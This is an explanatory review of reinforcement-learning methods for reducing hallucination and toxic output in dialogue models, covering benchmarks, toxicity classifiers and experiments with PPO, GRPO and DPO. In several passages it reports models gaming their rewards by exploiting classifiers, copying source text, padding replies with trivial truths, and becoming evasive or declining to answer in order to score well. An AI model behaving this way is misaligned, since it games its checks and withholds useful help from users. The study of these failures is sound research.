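# Training dialogue models with reinforcement learning against both hallucination and toxic output, and whether the two goals conflict

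## What hallucination and toxicity are, and how reinforcement learning trains a dialogue model

A dialogue model is a language model that replies to a user's messages, as ChatGPT does. Developers first train a neural network to predict the next word in a very large body of text, much of it from the web, and then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. The first stage teaches the model to imitate what people write, including their mistakes and insults. This is at least partly why a dialogue model may make false or unsupported claims, which researchers call hallucination, and may write insulting, hateful or threatening language, which they call toxic output.

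Early tests found that both failures were common. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) tested the language models of the time on 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. The best model, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3, answered 58% truthfully, compared with 94% for a human participant. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) gave five models the first halves of sentences from the web to complete. Even when the first half was harmless, GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries for 48% of the sentences. Neither group expected more imitation of web text to solve the problem. Lin and colleagues recommended training toward a different goal, and Gehman and colleagues called it crucial to steer a model after its initial training.

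Reinforcement learning is one way to train a dialogue model. The model writes replies, each reply receives a score, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Developers use this method against both hallucination and toxic output, often in the same model, which raises the question of whether reducing one increases the other. Studies of that question use terms such as "hallucination", "safety" and "refusal" in different senses, and some apparent conflicts between the two goals come only from these differences in definition.

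### False statements and unsupported ones

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for hallucination, gives a typical example. A user asks a model about a nonexistent Hong Kong bookstore named Storyhouse, and the model replies that Storyhouse is a known bookstore with unique collections of novels. The model should have said that it knows of no such shop.

The statement here is both false and unsupported, but a statement can be one without the other. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a model summarising an article that places the Eiffel Tower in Paris. If the summary places the tower in Rome, it contradicts the article. If it adds that Paris has Europe's largest rainforest, it goes beyond the article. Many papers, including the survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), call the contradiction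 "intrinsic" and the addition "extrinsic". An addition may also be true. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), another survey, counts a correct statement as a hallucination if nothing in the training data supports it, on the ground that the model was right by luck.

Conversely, a false answer may not count as a hallucination. Bang and colleagues describe a model whose training data ends in September 2023 and which, after the 2024 Paris games, names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics host. They call this a lack of factuality rather than a hallucination, because the answer is consistent with the training data. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) makes the same distinction and warns that the choice of definition directly shapes what a benchmark measures. The distinction is reasonable because a model with outdated knowledge needs newer information,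 while a model that invents facts needs to stop doing so. But researchers use benchmarks for the two interchangeably, which Bang and colleagues criticize, and covering all of that work requires a wide definition, in which a hallucination is a statement by the model that is false, or that its source or evidence does not support.

Faithfulness is the narrower property of agreeing with the source text or task that the user supplied, and it can conflict with truth. In another example from *HalluLens*, a document claims that the 2024 Olympics took place on Mars, and the user asks where they took place according to the document. The model answers Paris, which is true but unfaithful to the document.

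### Toxic wording, harmful compliance and two ways of declining

Suppose a user asks for help with fractions and the model replies that anyone who still needs such help is too stupid to teach. The request was harmless, but the reply is toxic output because its wording is insulting. Now suppose a user asks for an email that will trick pensioners into giving up their bank details, and the model writes a polite, convincing one. This is harmful compliance, which means carrying out a harmful request, even though the email contains no offensive language. A model can commit either fault without the other, so training that removes insults won't necessarily stop the model from writing the fraudulent email.

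A model can also decline to answer in two ways. It refuses when answering would hurt people, as with the fraudulent email, and abstains when it lacks the knowledge, as with the question about Storyhouse. The field's terms don't keep the two apart. Bang and colleagues use "false refusal rate" for the share of answerable questions on which a model says it doesn't know, which is abstention. In safety research the same phrase would suggest over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, so figures under that heading aren't comparable between the two kinds of study.

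### The training loop

In reinforcement learning, the dialogue model is called the policy, which is a probability distribution over replies y given a prompt x.

1. The training program draws a prompt from a collection, for example the question about Storyhouse.
2. The policy writes a reply, drawing each word (strictly, each token, a word or piece of a word) at random according to its probabilities, so that the same prompt can yield different replies.
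3. A reward function turns prompt and reply into a single number, r(x,y).
4. An algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters so that replies with high reward become more probable and replies with low reward less so.
5. A penalty charges the policy for moving away from the model it started from.

The reward can come from a toxicity classifier, from a program that checks claims against documents, or from a reward model, which is a second network that predicts human judgments. To build a reward model, developers show people two replies to the same prompt and record which one they prefer. They then train the network to give the preferred reply a higher score. In the usual formula, the probability that people prefer reply A to reply B depends only on the difference between the two scores. Training then adjusts the policy to raise the reward model's scores, which only roughly predict human judgments.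 *More RLHF, More Trust?* (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2024) used a public reward model that picked the reply people preferred in 69% of new pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

Together, reward and penalty form the quantity that training maximises:

E[r(x,y)] − β·KL(policy, starting model)

The first term is the average reward over prompts and the policy's own replies. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Here it is the average, over the policy's replies, of the logarithm of the ratio between a reply's probability under the policy and its probability under the starting model. A larger β penalizes this difference more heavily. Without the penalty, the policy could drift into strange text that happens to score well with a flawed reward model.

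The policy that maximises the objective gives each reply its old probability multiplied by e^(r/β), rescaled so that all probabilities add up to one. Suppose the model has only two possible replies to the Storyhouse question. The invented description has a starting probability of 90% and a reward of 0, and "I know of no such shop" has a starting probability of 10% and a reward of 1. With β at 0.5, the probability of the honest reply rises to about 45%. It rises to about 86% with β at 0.25, and to more than 99.9% with β at 0.1. Lowering β therefore moves the model further from its old habits, including the bad ones, but also makes it more sensitive to any errors in the reward.

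Four training methods recur in the literature.

Supervised fine-tuning usually comes first and involves no reward. Developers collect good replies that people wrote or chose, and train the model to make those replies more probable. The training data doesn't include replies marked as bad.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is the classic algorithm for the loop above. An additional network estimates the expected reward, and PPO makes replies that score above the estimate more likely and replies that score below it less likely. It also removes the benefit of shifting the probabilities beyond a set limit in any single update, which keeps training stable.

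GRPO, or group relative policy optimization, doesn't use the estimating network. It samples a group of replies to the same prompt and compares each one's score with the group's average. If two out of eight replies earn a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, training makes those two more probable and the other six less probable. If all eight earn the same reward, the comparison provides no training signal.

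Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on a fixed set of preference pairs, each with a chosen and a rejected reply. It widens the gap in probability between the two, measured relative to the starting model. It needs neither a separate reward model nor new replies from the model being trained. DPO is not strictly reinforcement learning, but its formula follows from the same objective, and studies commonly test it alongside PPO.

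### Measuring toxic output

For most of the past decade, researchers usually measured toxicity with Perspective API, a free web service from the Google subsidiary Jigsaw. It scores a text from 0 to 1 by how likely readers are to find it "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and leave the discussion. Researchers often call a text toxic if it scores above 0.5. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found 241 papers that use or study the service, 61 of which used it to evaluate language models. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will run only until December 31, 2026, but many published results will still depend on it.

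Gehman and colleagues checked Perspective's scores against their own reading and agreed with it on 88% of 100 web documents but only 80% of 100 texts by GPT-2. The tool was therefore less accurate on machine-written text, the kind that matters here. Its errors also follow patterns. Hartmann and colleagues collect cases in which it scored African-American English and harmless sentences that name an identity, such as "I am a gay man", as toxic, but missed hatred without slurs. One abusive Hindi word scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97. In *Toxic Bias*, Nogara, Pierri and colleagues found that Perspective wrongly scores German as more toxic than other languages.

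Perspective's worst flaw for dialogue is that it scores a text without its context, and scores only the first 501 characters. Whether a reply is cruel often depends on what the user has just written. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), which ranked dozens of models partly with Perspective, concedes that measuring toxicity requires more context, and more clarity about who is judging, than its own test provides. The score also doesn't measure whether a model complies with harmful requests. The courteous email to the pensioners would probably score near zero, and Hartmann and colleagues rightly object to studies that present a toxicity score as a measure of a model's safety.

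Toxicity scores also depend on when they were measured, because Jigsaw retrained its Perspective classifier without numbering the versions. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored the sentence openings in *RealToxicityPrompts* and found that the number rated toxic had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676, although the text was unchanged. One OpenAI model rose from 35th to 23rd in a ranking of 37 when its old output was rescored. A paper that compares its own new scores with older published ones can therefore report an improvement that training did not produce. Hartmann and colleagues also warn that researchers have used Perspective both to label training data and to grade the resulting models, so a model that has learned the classifier's errors scores well for them. The same risk arises whenever one classifier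 provides both the training reward and the test score.

A dialogue model can give many replies to one prompt, so researchers need a way to combine their toxicity scores. They usually report expected maximum toxicity, which is the highest score among several sampled replies to a prompt, averaged over all prompts. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) follows Gehman and colleagues in taking 25 samples per prompt, *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024) takes ten, and Li and colleagues take five. These differences matter because the expected maximum rises with the number of samples. GPT-2, writing without a prompt, reached 0.44 with 25 samples and 0.65 with 100. The measure also ignores how many of the replies are toxic, so one vile reply in 25 gives the same result as 25 equally vile replies. Careful studies therefore report a second figure, such as the average toxicity over all samples.

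### Measuring hallucination

TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions by Lin and colleagues, is a standard test of truthfulness. In the original version, the model writes an answer, and people or a specially trained classifier judge whether the answer asserts anything false. Li and colleagues used a multiple-choice version, which is easier to score, and counted correct choices. Choosing a true sentence from a list is a different skill from not writing false ones, so results from one version should not be substituted for results from the other.

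The questions cover popular misconceptions, such as whether cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis or what happens to someone who smashes a mirror, so they test for only a small part of hallucination. A model may answer them all correctly and still invent nonexistent bookstores. Bang and colleagues also report that the test has become less useful because its questions have appeared in training data, and that some of its reference answers are wrong.

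Longer replies need a different measure, precision, which is the share of a reply's claims that evidence supports. In Bang and colleagues' version, a language model splits the reply into single claims, a search finds Wikipedia passages for each claim, and a language model decides whether the passages support it. Because a model can raise its precision by writing one safe sentence, Bang and colleagues add a recall score, which credits supported claims up to a target of 32 per reply. The two scores can differ considerably. Mistral-Nemo reached 67% recall with only 38% precision, whereas Claude 3 Haiku reached 59% recall with 65% precision. Because the evidence comes from Wikipedia, the method also counts true claims missing from it as unsupported and false claims that appear in it as supported.

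### Measuring harmful compliance

Attack success rate is the share of harmful test prompts that get an unsafe answer. Some tests use the prompts unchanged, while others disguise them, for instance by adding an instruction to begin the answer with "Sure, here's". A person or another model then judges whether each answer is unsafe.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that attack success rates often can't be validly compared across studies, because the prompts, judges and number of attempts differ. Some studies count an attack as successful if any of many tries works, while others allow a single try. If each try has a 2% chance of working, the same model gets a rate of 2% with one try and about 64% with 50. Chouldechova and colleagues liken such comparisons to comparing the two-year survival of patients on one treatment with the three-year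 survival of patients on another.

They also observe that most studies of this kind equate safety with refusal. The refusal rate doesn't measure rude wording in harmless conversations, false statements, or whether the model is still helpful.

### The model that declines everything

A model that answers every message with "No comment" is useless, but it scores perfectly on every measure of failure. It never states anything false, it is never rude, and its attack success rate is zero. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that such a model is perfectly truthful under their definition. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) likewise told human raters to mark "I have no comment" as truthful but not informative. *GLaM* (2021), which describes a large Google language model, assigns an empty continuation a toxicity of 0.0 and notes that this could represent a chatbot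 that refuses to respond.

Real models come closer to this than one might expect. Bang and colleagues asked 13 models 5,000 short questions whose answers are in Wikipedia. They report the error rate only for the questions a model attempted, but one can work out the results for all the questions from their figures.

| Model | Abstained | Wrong or unverifiable answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
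| GPT-4o | 4.1% | 43.3% | 52.6% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 56.8% | 11.6% | 31.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.1% | 8.2% | 8.7% |
| "No comment" to everything (hypothetical) | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The smallest Llama gave one-fifth as many wrong answers as GPT-4o because it declined to answer more often. When it did answer, it was wrong 48% of the time, slightly more often than GPT-4o at 45%. Similarly, 58% of GPT-3's answers on TruthfulQA were true, but only 21% were both true and informative.

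If the reward only subtracts points for false claims and offensive words, no reply can score higher than "No comment", so reinforcement learning will push the model toward that reply on every prompt where the alternatives carry some risk. The KL penalty only slows this shift. Developers can counter it by also rewarding correct answers, or by rewarding abstention only when the model lacks the knowledge to answer. Safety researchers can test for over-refusal with harmless requests that sound dangerous.

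An experiment on either failure therefore also has to measure whether the model still gives useful answers. Depending on the test, this measure may be the share of all questions answered correctly, the share of answers that are both true and informative, the recall of supported claims, or the share of harmless requests that the model fulfils. If hallucination and toxicity both fall but the model has also stopped answering, the result proves little about whether the two goals are compatible.

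## Training against toxic language

To train a dialogue model against toxic language, developers need to score how offensive each reply is. The simplest way is to use a classifier, a program trained on labelled comments to estimate the probability that a text is toxic. Suppose a user insults the model and the model insults the user back. If the classifier gives the reply a toxicity of 0.95, the training program sets the reward to −0.95 and subtracts the KL penalty, and PPO then makes the words of that reply less probable. A friendly reply to the same insult might have a toxicity of 0.02 and so a reward of −0.02, which is higher than the model usually gets for such a message, so PPO makes its words more probable.

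Developers can also collect preference pairs, labelled by people or by another language model, and use them to train a reward model or for DPO. They can instead write rules, such as a ban on insults, and train a model to detect when a reply breaks one, as DeepMind did for its dialogue model Sparrow. A classifier costs less than either method because it can score millions of replies without new human judgments, but the dialogue model also learns from the classifier's mistakes.

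### An early experiment with a chatbot

Saleh, Jaques and colleagues (2020) believed their paper, *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Open-Domain Dialog*, was the first to use reinforcement learning against toxicity in open-ended conversation. They trained a small chatbot on 109,000 conversations from a Reddit forum for casual chat, then let it talk to a frozen copy of itself for seven utterances at a time. A classifier trained on 160,000 labelled comments estimated the probability that what the chatbot wrote was toxic, and this probability counted as a negative reward.

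To write an utterance, the chatbot first draws a list of 600 numbers that represents the whole utterance, then uses the list to choose the words one by one. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts only the choice of words. The "hierarchical" version also adjusts how the chatbot draws the list, which should help with goals that depend on a whole utterance, such as not repeating an earlier one. The two versions did equally well against toxicity. Saleh and colleagues think this is because toxicity depends mostly on the choice of words.

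To check the results without the classifier, they counted swear words in the replies to 10,000 test messages. The original chatbot swore in 1.5% of its replies, and training against toxicity cut this to less than a third of that rate. However, counting swear words misses hostility in polite language.

The researchers also asked 100 paid volunteers to chat with the bots and rate them on four seven-point scales. The ratings are little help in judging whether reducing toxicity made the chatbot worse in other ways, because the volunteers did not rate the original chatbot in the same round as the version trained only against toxicity. A second round did include the original, which scored 14.27 in total, compared with 14.49 for the hierarchical version and 13.84 for the word-level one. But the reward used to train those two versions combined five goals, and toxicity had only 5% of the weight.

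### Judging a reply in its conversation

Suppose a user writes that immigrants are vermin and the model answers, "I couldn't agree more." A classifier that scores only the reply will rate it harmless, and training will make that reply more likely. To prevent this, the reward has to depend on the preceding conversation as well.

Villate-Castillo, Sanz and Del Ser, in *Mitigating Toxicity in Dialogue Agents through Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, built such a reward for BlenderBot 1, a chatbot with 90 million parameters. It works in two stages:

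1. Two public classifiers score the reply alone. Perspective API covers open insults, and Microsoft's ToxiGen HateBERT covers veiled hostility. A simple formula combines their scores into a verdict, and if the verdict is "toxic", the reward is −1.
2. If the reply passes, a third classifier, which the researchers trained themselves, scores it together with the conversation so far. The reward is −1 if this classifier rates the reply toxic and +1 if it doesn't.

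To find messages that provoke toxic replies, they ran 1.5 million comments from the politics board of the forum 4chan through a version of BlenderBot that they had already fine-tuned on constructive answers to toxic remarks. 14.1% of the comments drew a reply that their reward classed as toxic. The third classifier, which considers context, alone accounted for 4.6 of those percentage points, so without it the reward would have scored about a third of the toxic replies as good. But this classifier was right on only 87% of test examples, and its difficulties included replies that agree with a toxic remark, as in the example about immigrants.

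PPO then reduced the share of toxic replies on a test set of these comments from 23.9% to 4.9% in the best of three runs. In the worst run, BlenderBot always used its most probable next word during training, and toxicity fell only to 10.9%. The best run used the same mix of comments but sampled words at random, which gives PPO more varied replies to learn from. The third run used the most probable word, as the worst run did, but raised the share of provoking comments in training from 20% to 50%, and toxicity fell to 5.9%.

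These figures describe replies to comments from a hostile forum, so BlenderBot was probably much less toxic in ordinary conversation from the start. The researchers also apparently measured toxicity with the same classifiers that supplied the reward, which may exaggerate the improvement.

### When the model avoids naming minorities

If the reward comes from a classifier that rates harmless sentences as toxic because they mention a minority, the model learns to avoid the subject. Suppose the classifier gives "My neighbour is a gay man who grows roses" a toxicity score of 0.60 and the same sentence without "gay" a score of 0.05, though neither is offensive. If these scores are the penalties and β is 0.1, the policy that maximises the training objective makes the first sentence about 245 times less probable, relative to the second, than it was before training.

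Two studies from 2021 found harm of this kind, as summarised by Faal, Schmitt and Yu (2022) in *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models*. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl and colleagues found that detoxified models covered marginalized groups and their dialects less well. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu and colleagues found that the models became worse at handling the language these groups use. Stronger detoxification increased the bias. Both studies examined earlier methods, such as retraining a model on harmless text or steering its word choice with a classifier, and not reinforcement learning. The same problem should arise with reinforcement learning, because the biased classifier also guides that training.

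Faal and colleagues tried to remove the bias from the reward itself. They trained a classifier on six tasks at once, using 1.8 million comments published by Jigsaw. It had to detect toxicity, identify its type, and recognise which genders, religions, ethnic groups and sexual orientations a comment mentions. The idea is that a network that learns to recognise "Muslim" as the name of a religious group will be less likely to treat the word as a sign of abuse. The additional tasks made the classifier more accurate. It caught 90% of toxic comments, compared with 71% for a version trained on toxicity alone, and 89% of the comments it flagged were toxic, compared with 83%.

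Faal and colleagues used this classifier as the reward for PPO on the smallest version of GPT-2, which continues text and is not a dialogue model. On 2,000 toxic sentence openings, expected maximum toxicity over 20 continuations fell from 0.64 to 0.17. The best of the three alternative methods, further ordinary training on non-toxic text, reached 0.49. They then tested sentence openings about particular groups, and the table shows how often at least one of 20 continuations was toxic.

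| Subject of the opening | Original GPT-2 | Further training on non-toxic text | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Americans | 37% | 21% | 1.8% |
| African Americans | 45% | 25% | 1.8% |
| Asian Americans | 37% | 21% | 3.4% |
| Latino Americans | 43% | 28% | 2.0% |

PPO reduced toxicity for every group and closed the gap between African and European Americans. This is good evidence that the model insults these groups less, but it does not show that the model still writes about them, because a model that changed the subject after every mention of a group would score just as well. It is also unclear how much the six tasks contributed. Faal and colleagues report no PPO run with the simpler classifier as the reward, so the improvement may come mostly from PPO. Jigsaw built Perspective, which scored the test outputs, and also published the comments used to train the reward classifier, so the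 two classifiers may share some errors.

### Loss of fluency

Nonsense is rarely offensive, so a reward for avoiding toxic language doesn't discourage it. GPT-2 wrote recognisable English when Faal and colleagues trained it with a KL penalty, but when they removed the penalty, it began to repeat fragments such as "cour" and "prec" until the continuation ended.

They measured the remaining damage by perplexity, which is lower when a text is more predictable to a language model. Perplexity stayed within 10% of the original model's for openings about gender and ethnic groups, but rose from 71 to 95 for openings about religion. An average over all subjects would have hidden this rise for religion, one of the subjects that the reward was supposed to protect.

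Fluency is hard to compare across methods because a model that has moved further from its starting point is usually both less toxic and less fluent. A method that produces better text than another may simply have removed less toxicity. *RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared text quality at matched toxicity.

Liu and colleagues' method tries to find the examples that harm training. After a few rounds of PPO, it estimates how the final policy would have changed without each example. It then discards up to a tenth of the examples, starting with those that had the worst estimated effect, and repeats the rounds with the rest. They tested this on GPT-Neo, an open model with 2.7 billion parameters, which again continued texts rather than holding conversations. The reward was the raw score that a hate-speech classifier gives to the label "not hate". A probability hardly rises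 once the classifier is 99% certain, but a raw score has no upper limit, so the model can keep earning reward by making already harmless text look even safer to the classifier. A KL penalty with β = 0.4 discouraged this.

On average, the filtered training reduced toxicity more than three times as fast as ordinary PPO. At equal toxicity its text was also somewhat better:

| Measure | Filtered training | Baseline |
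|---|---|---|
| Median perplexity (lower is better) | 43.4 ± 2.6 | 50.5 ± 5.3 |
| Share of distinct two-word sequences (higher is better) | 0.79 ± 0.01 | 0.72 ± 0.03 |
| Repetition of four-word sequences (lower is better) | 0.0037 ± 0.0013 | 0.0046 ± 0.0010 |

With only three runs per method, the difference in perplexity is uncertain and the difference in repetition could easily be chance. The clearest result is the greater variety of two-word sequences. The baseline appears to be ordinary PPO rather than GPT-Neo before any reinforcement learning, so the comparison shows that one training method does less damage than the other, but not how much damage either does.

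A more serious problem is that the classifier used to test for toxicity comes from a toolkit for Danish, while the test prompts were English comments from Wikipedia. Liu and colleagues sensibly used a different classifier for the reward, so that they could check that the model hadn't just learned to exploit it. But if the test classifier can't judge English reliably, neither the reduction in toxicity nor the matching is well supported.

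### Dull and evasive replies

A model can also stay fluent and avoid offence by saying very little. Villate-Castillo and colleagues trained BlenderBot for 100 rounds, but it usually learned what it needed in the first 10 to 20. After that, its replies depended less on the user's message, and it fell back on a stock reply: "I'm not sure what you're talking about. What do you mean by ... ?" Automatic scores for grammar and coherence rose slightly during training. In the best run, grammar rose from 0.82 to 0.84 and coherence from 0.988 to 0.991. Such scores do little to detect this fault, since the stock question is grammatical and fits almost any conversation.

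Kim and Lee (2024), in *Adversarial DPO*, measured evasiveness directly. They used the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to compare ordinary DPO with their own variant, which also trains on toxic replies.

They first fine-tuned the model on normal conversations and on 8,000 that ended in an unsafe reply, each tagged with a special marker. The model then wrote toxic replies when given the marker and ordinary replies otherwise. In the next stage, it wrote two ordinary replies and one toxic reply for each conversation. A larger Llama model labelled one ordinary reply "chosen" and the other "rejected".

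Adversarial DPO widens the gap in probability between the chosen reply and the toxic one by adding a second term to the ordinary DPO objective. Kim and Lee argue that the labels "chosen" and "rejected" can be ambiguous because a reply may be rejected for many reasons, whereas the toxic example makes clear what the model should avoid.

GPT-4 then judged the replies to 772 provoking conversations and to a set of ordinary ones. The indented rows show models that started from the model above them.

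| Training | Toxic (provoking) | Evasive (provoking) | Evasive (ordinary) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning without toxic replies | 4.7% | 35.1% | 9.4% |
| – then DPO | 0.1% | 56.0% | 23.7% |
| Fine-tuning with toxic replies | 13.3% | 31.7% | 2.2% |
| – then DPO | 0.2% | 41.5% | 10.9% |
| – then adversarial DPO | 1.2% | 33.9% | 2.7% |

Ordinary DPO almost eliminated toxic replies but made many more replies evasive. Applied to the first starting model, it produced about 36 fewer toxic replies and about 161 more evasive ones. An evasive answer to a provocation may be quite appropriate, but in ordinary conversation it isn't. There, the share of evasive replies more than doubled, even though only 0.2% of replies had been toxic before training. This is close to over-refusal, although a vague answer can be evasive without refusing anything.

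Adversarial DPO avoided most of this increase in evasiveness. In the last two rows, which give the fairest comparison because they share a starting model, evasiveness on provoking conversations rose by about 10 points with ordinary DPO and by 2 with the adversarial version. But the adversarial version left about nine toxic replies among the 772, compared with one or two for ordinary DPO. Developers of a companion chatbot and of a homework helper for children might reasonably choose different methods. Kim and Lee trained each model only once, and GPT-4's verdicts matched human ones only moderately well, so small differences in the table aren't very reliable.

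### Whether the replies were true

Saleh and colleagues had people rate quality, fluency, variety and relevance. Faal and colleagues measured perplexity, and Liu and colleagues measured perplexity, variety and repetition. Villate-Castillo and colleagues measured grammar and coherence, and Kim and Lee measured coherence and evasiveness. None of these measures tests whether a reply is factually accurate.

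A toxicity reward doesn't test whether a reply is true, so a polite falsehood gets the same reward as a polite truth. When a user called Saleh and colleagues' chatbot an idiot, the version trained against toxicity answered, "i'm in my sunroom a lot and it's a big deal to me." This is false, since a chatbot has no sunroom, but the toxicity reward doesn't discourage it. By contrast, BlenderBot's stock question makes hardly any claim that could be false, so a model that used it constantly would hallucinate less. Training against toxicity could therefore increase or decrease hallucination, and BlenderBot's drop from 24% to 5% toxic replies doesn't show whether its false statements increased, decreased or stayed the same.

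## Training against hallucination

A classifier can often recognise an insult from its words alone, but it can't recognise a false statement that way. The false sentence "Storyhouse is a known bookstore in Hong Kong" reads just as well as a true one about a real shop. A reward against hallucination therefore has to compare the reply with something else, such as a text the user supplied, documents from a search, or the known answer to a question. DeepMind showed evidence to the people who rated its model Sparrow. Because people are too slow to check every reply in a long training run, researchers have tried to automate the comparison.

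### Agreement with a supplied text

The comparison is easiest when the model receives a passage and has to answer from it. *Blending Reward Functions via Few Expert Demonstrations* (2023) describes training T5-base, a small language model, with PPO for such conversations. The reward combines two automatic similarity scores. SacreBLEU counts the word sequences a reply shares with one written by a person. BERTScore compares the reply with the supplied passage, using a language model so that paraphrases also count as similar.

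A single weight sets the balance between the two scores. To choose it, the researchers had an expert compare 25 pairs of replies by two OpenAI models for each dataset, then took the weight whose rewards correlated best with the expert's choices. The best correlation was 0.23 on one dataset and 0.29 on the other. With 25 pairs, chance can produce correlations of that size, so there is little evidence that the reward captures what the expert valued.

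The effect of PPO training depended on the passages. In the MultiDoc2Dial dataset, passages average 106 tokens, and much of the text is irrelevant to the question. PPO raised SacreBLEU on this dataset from 25.4 with supervised fine-tuning to 31.2, and left BERTScore almost unchanged (91.1 to 91.5). In the FaithDial dataset, passages average 27 tokens and contain little beyond the answer. Word overlap between reply and passage rose from 75 to 95 on a 100-point scale, but SacreBLEU fell from 13.7 to 12.8 because the model had learned to copy. When a user who hoped to become an accountant asked to know more about accounting, the model repeated the passage almost word for word, including the list of "investors, creditors, management, and regulators".

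Copying is faithful but makes for poor conversation, and a high similarity score doesn't rule out a wrong answer. In one example, the passage says that learner permit holders of any age may drive only with a supervising driver, and a user asks whether people over 18 can drive alone with the permit. The version trained only for faithfulness answered "Yes," while the version trained on the blended reward correctly answered no.

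The researchers also tried a learned reward, a network that distinguishes human replies from the model's. It was right 96% of the time on FaithDial, but training the dialogue model with this reward cut its replies' word overlap with the passage from 75 to 52. They suspect the network relied on shortcuts, such as how much of the passage a reply repeats. If people copy less than the model does, such a network will reward the model for departing from the passage, whether or not the new text is accurate.

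### Checking each fact

Most questions to a chatbot come without a passage, and a reply may mix true and false claims. Suppose the model writes, "Alan Turing was an American mathematician born in 1911." Turing was a mathematician, but he was British and born in 1912. A single low score for the sentence would make all its words less probable, including "mathematician".

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation*, developed a method called RLFH that rewards each fact separately:

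1. The model being trained splits its own reply into sentences, and each sentence into atomic facts, which are statements that make a single claim.
2. A search retrieves Wikipedia passages for each fact. The model reads them and labels the fact correct, hedged correct, vague, hedged wrong or wrong. "Hedged" means that the reply expressed uncertainty, and "vague" means that the passages don't settle the matter.
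3. The model rates from 1 to 5 how informative each fact is as part of an answer to the question.
4. A program locates each fact in the reply and places its reward on the token where the statement ends.
5. PPO updates the model with these rewards.

The reward for truth is

α · f(truth label) · |g(informativeness)|

where f is positive for correct facts and negative for false or unverifiable ones. The factor g makes errors on important points cost more than errors on minor ones, and α sets the overall weight. In the example, the model gets a positive reward for "mathematician" and negative ones for "American" and "1911". Each sentence also earns a reward that grows with the logarithm of its total informativeness, so a sentence that conveys hardly anything costs the model points. Without this second reward, the model could avoid errors by writing almost nothing.

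Wen and colleagues trained two models on 10,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset about facts in Wikipedia. They tested the models on other HotpotQA questions, questions from the SQuADv2 dataset, and requests for biographies, and used a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, to check the facts. The average share of correct facts rose modestly, from 63.9% to 68.6% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 63.8% to 66.8% for Qwen2.5 7B. The alternatives tried on the same Llama model did worse. DPO on pairs of more and less factual replies reached 64.5%, and inference-time intervention, which steers the model's internal activity toward truth as it writes, reached 64.6%.

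The placement of the reward seems to matter. Llama reached 64.7% with a single reward for the whole reply, 66.9% with one per sentence, and 68.6% with one per fact.

In Wen and colleagues' experiments, self-checking produced average scores at least as high as those from any fixed judge. This may be because the judge can use the Wikipedia passages and doesn't have to rely on memory. They acknowledge the risk that a model that calls Turing American will approve its own mistake.

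### Checking the whole reply

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) also describes a check of single claims, but combines the results into one reward for the whole reply. An automatic checker called VeriScore extracts the claims, T in total, and counts how many of them documents support, F. The reward is

F/(T+1) + λ · log(1+F) + μ · (1 if the reply beats a reference model's, otherwise 0)

The first term is approximately precision. A reply with ten claims, eight of them supported, gets 8/11, or about 0.73. A reply whose only claim is supported gets 0.5. The second term rewards detail. For the third term, a language model compares the reply's quality and relevance with those of a reference model's reply. λ and μ weight the second and third terms.

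In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) propose a much simpler reward, Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward (Binary RAR). The model gets 1 if the retrieved documents contradict nothing in the reply, and 0 otherwise. They selected real user requests that call for facts and saved up to ten web pages for each. During training, a search picks the eight most relevant chunks of these pages, and Qwen3-32B compares the entire reply with them in one pass, which is two to four times as fast as checking claim by claim.

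All-or-nothing scoring removes one way of gaming the reward, although it seems wasteful to give a reply with one error the same 0 as a reply with 20. If four of a reply's five claims are true, its precision is 80%. The model can raise that to 95% by adding 15 trivial truths, without correcting the error. The binary reward stays at 0 until the model corrects or removes the false claim. Chen and colleagues found that training on VeriScore did lead to more superficial replies.

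The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO and compared several methods. In the table, the long replies are biographies and descriptions of other subjects, and the short ones answer questions about general facts and science. In AlpacaEval, a language model judges how well replies serve the user.

| Further training of Qwen3-8B | Wrong claims in long replies | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
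| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the most factual replies | 60.9% | 60.2% | 55.7 |
| DPO on factual preferences | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 |
| GRPO, general quality score | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 |
| GRPO, VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| GRPO, Binary RAR | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

Binary RAR reduced errors the most and kept nearly all of the AlpacaEval score, whereas training with VeriScore lowered that score by almost a quarter. Training on the general quality reward, a rating from 0 to 10 given by a language model, made long replies less accurate. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the rating by only 0.1.

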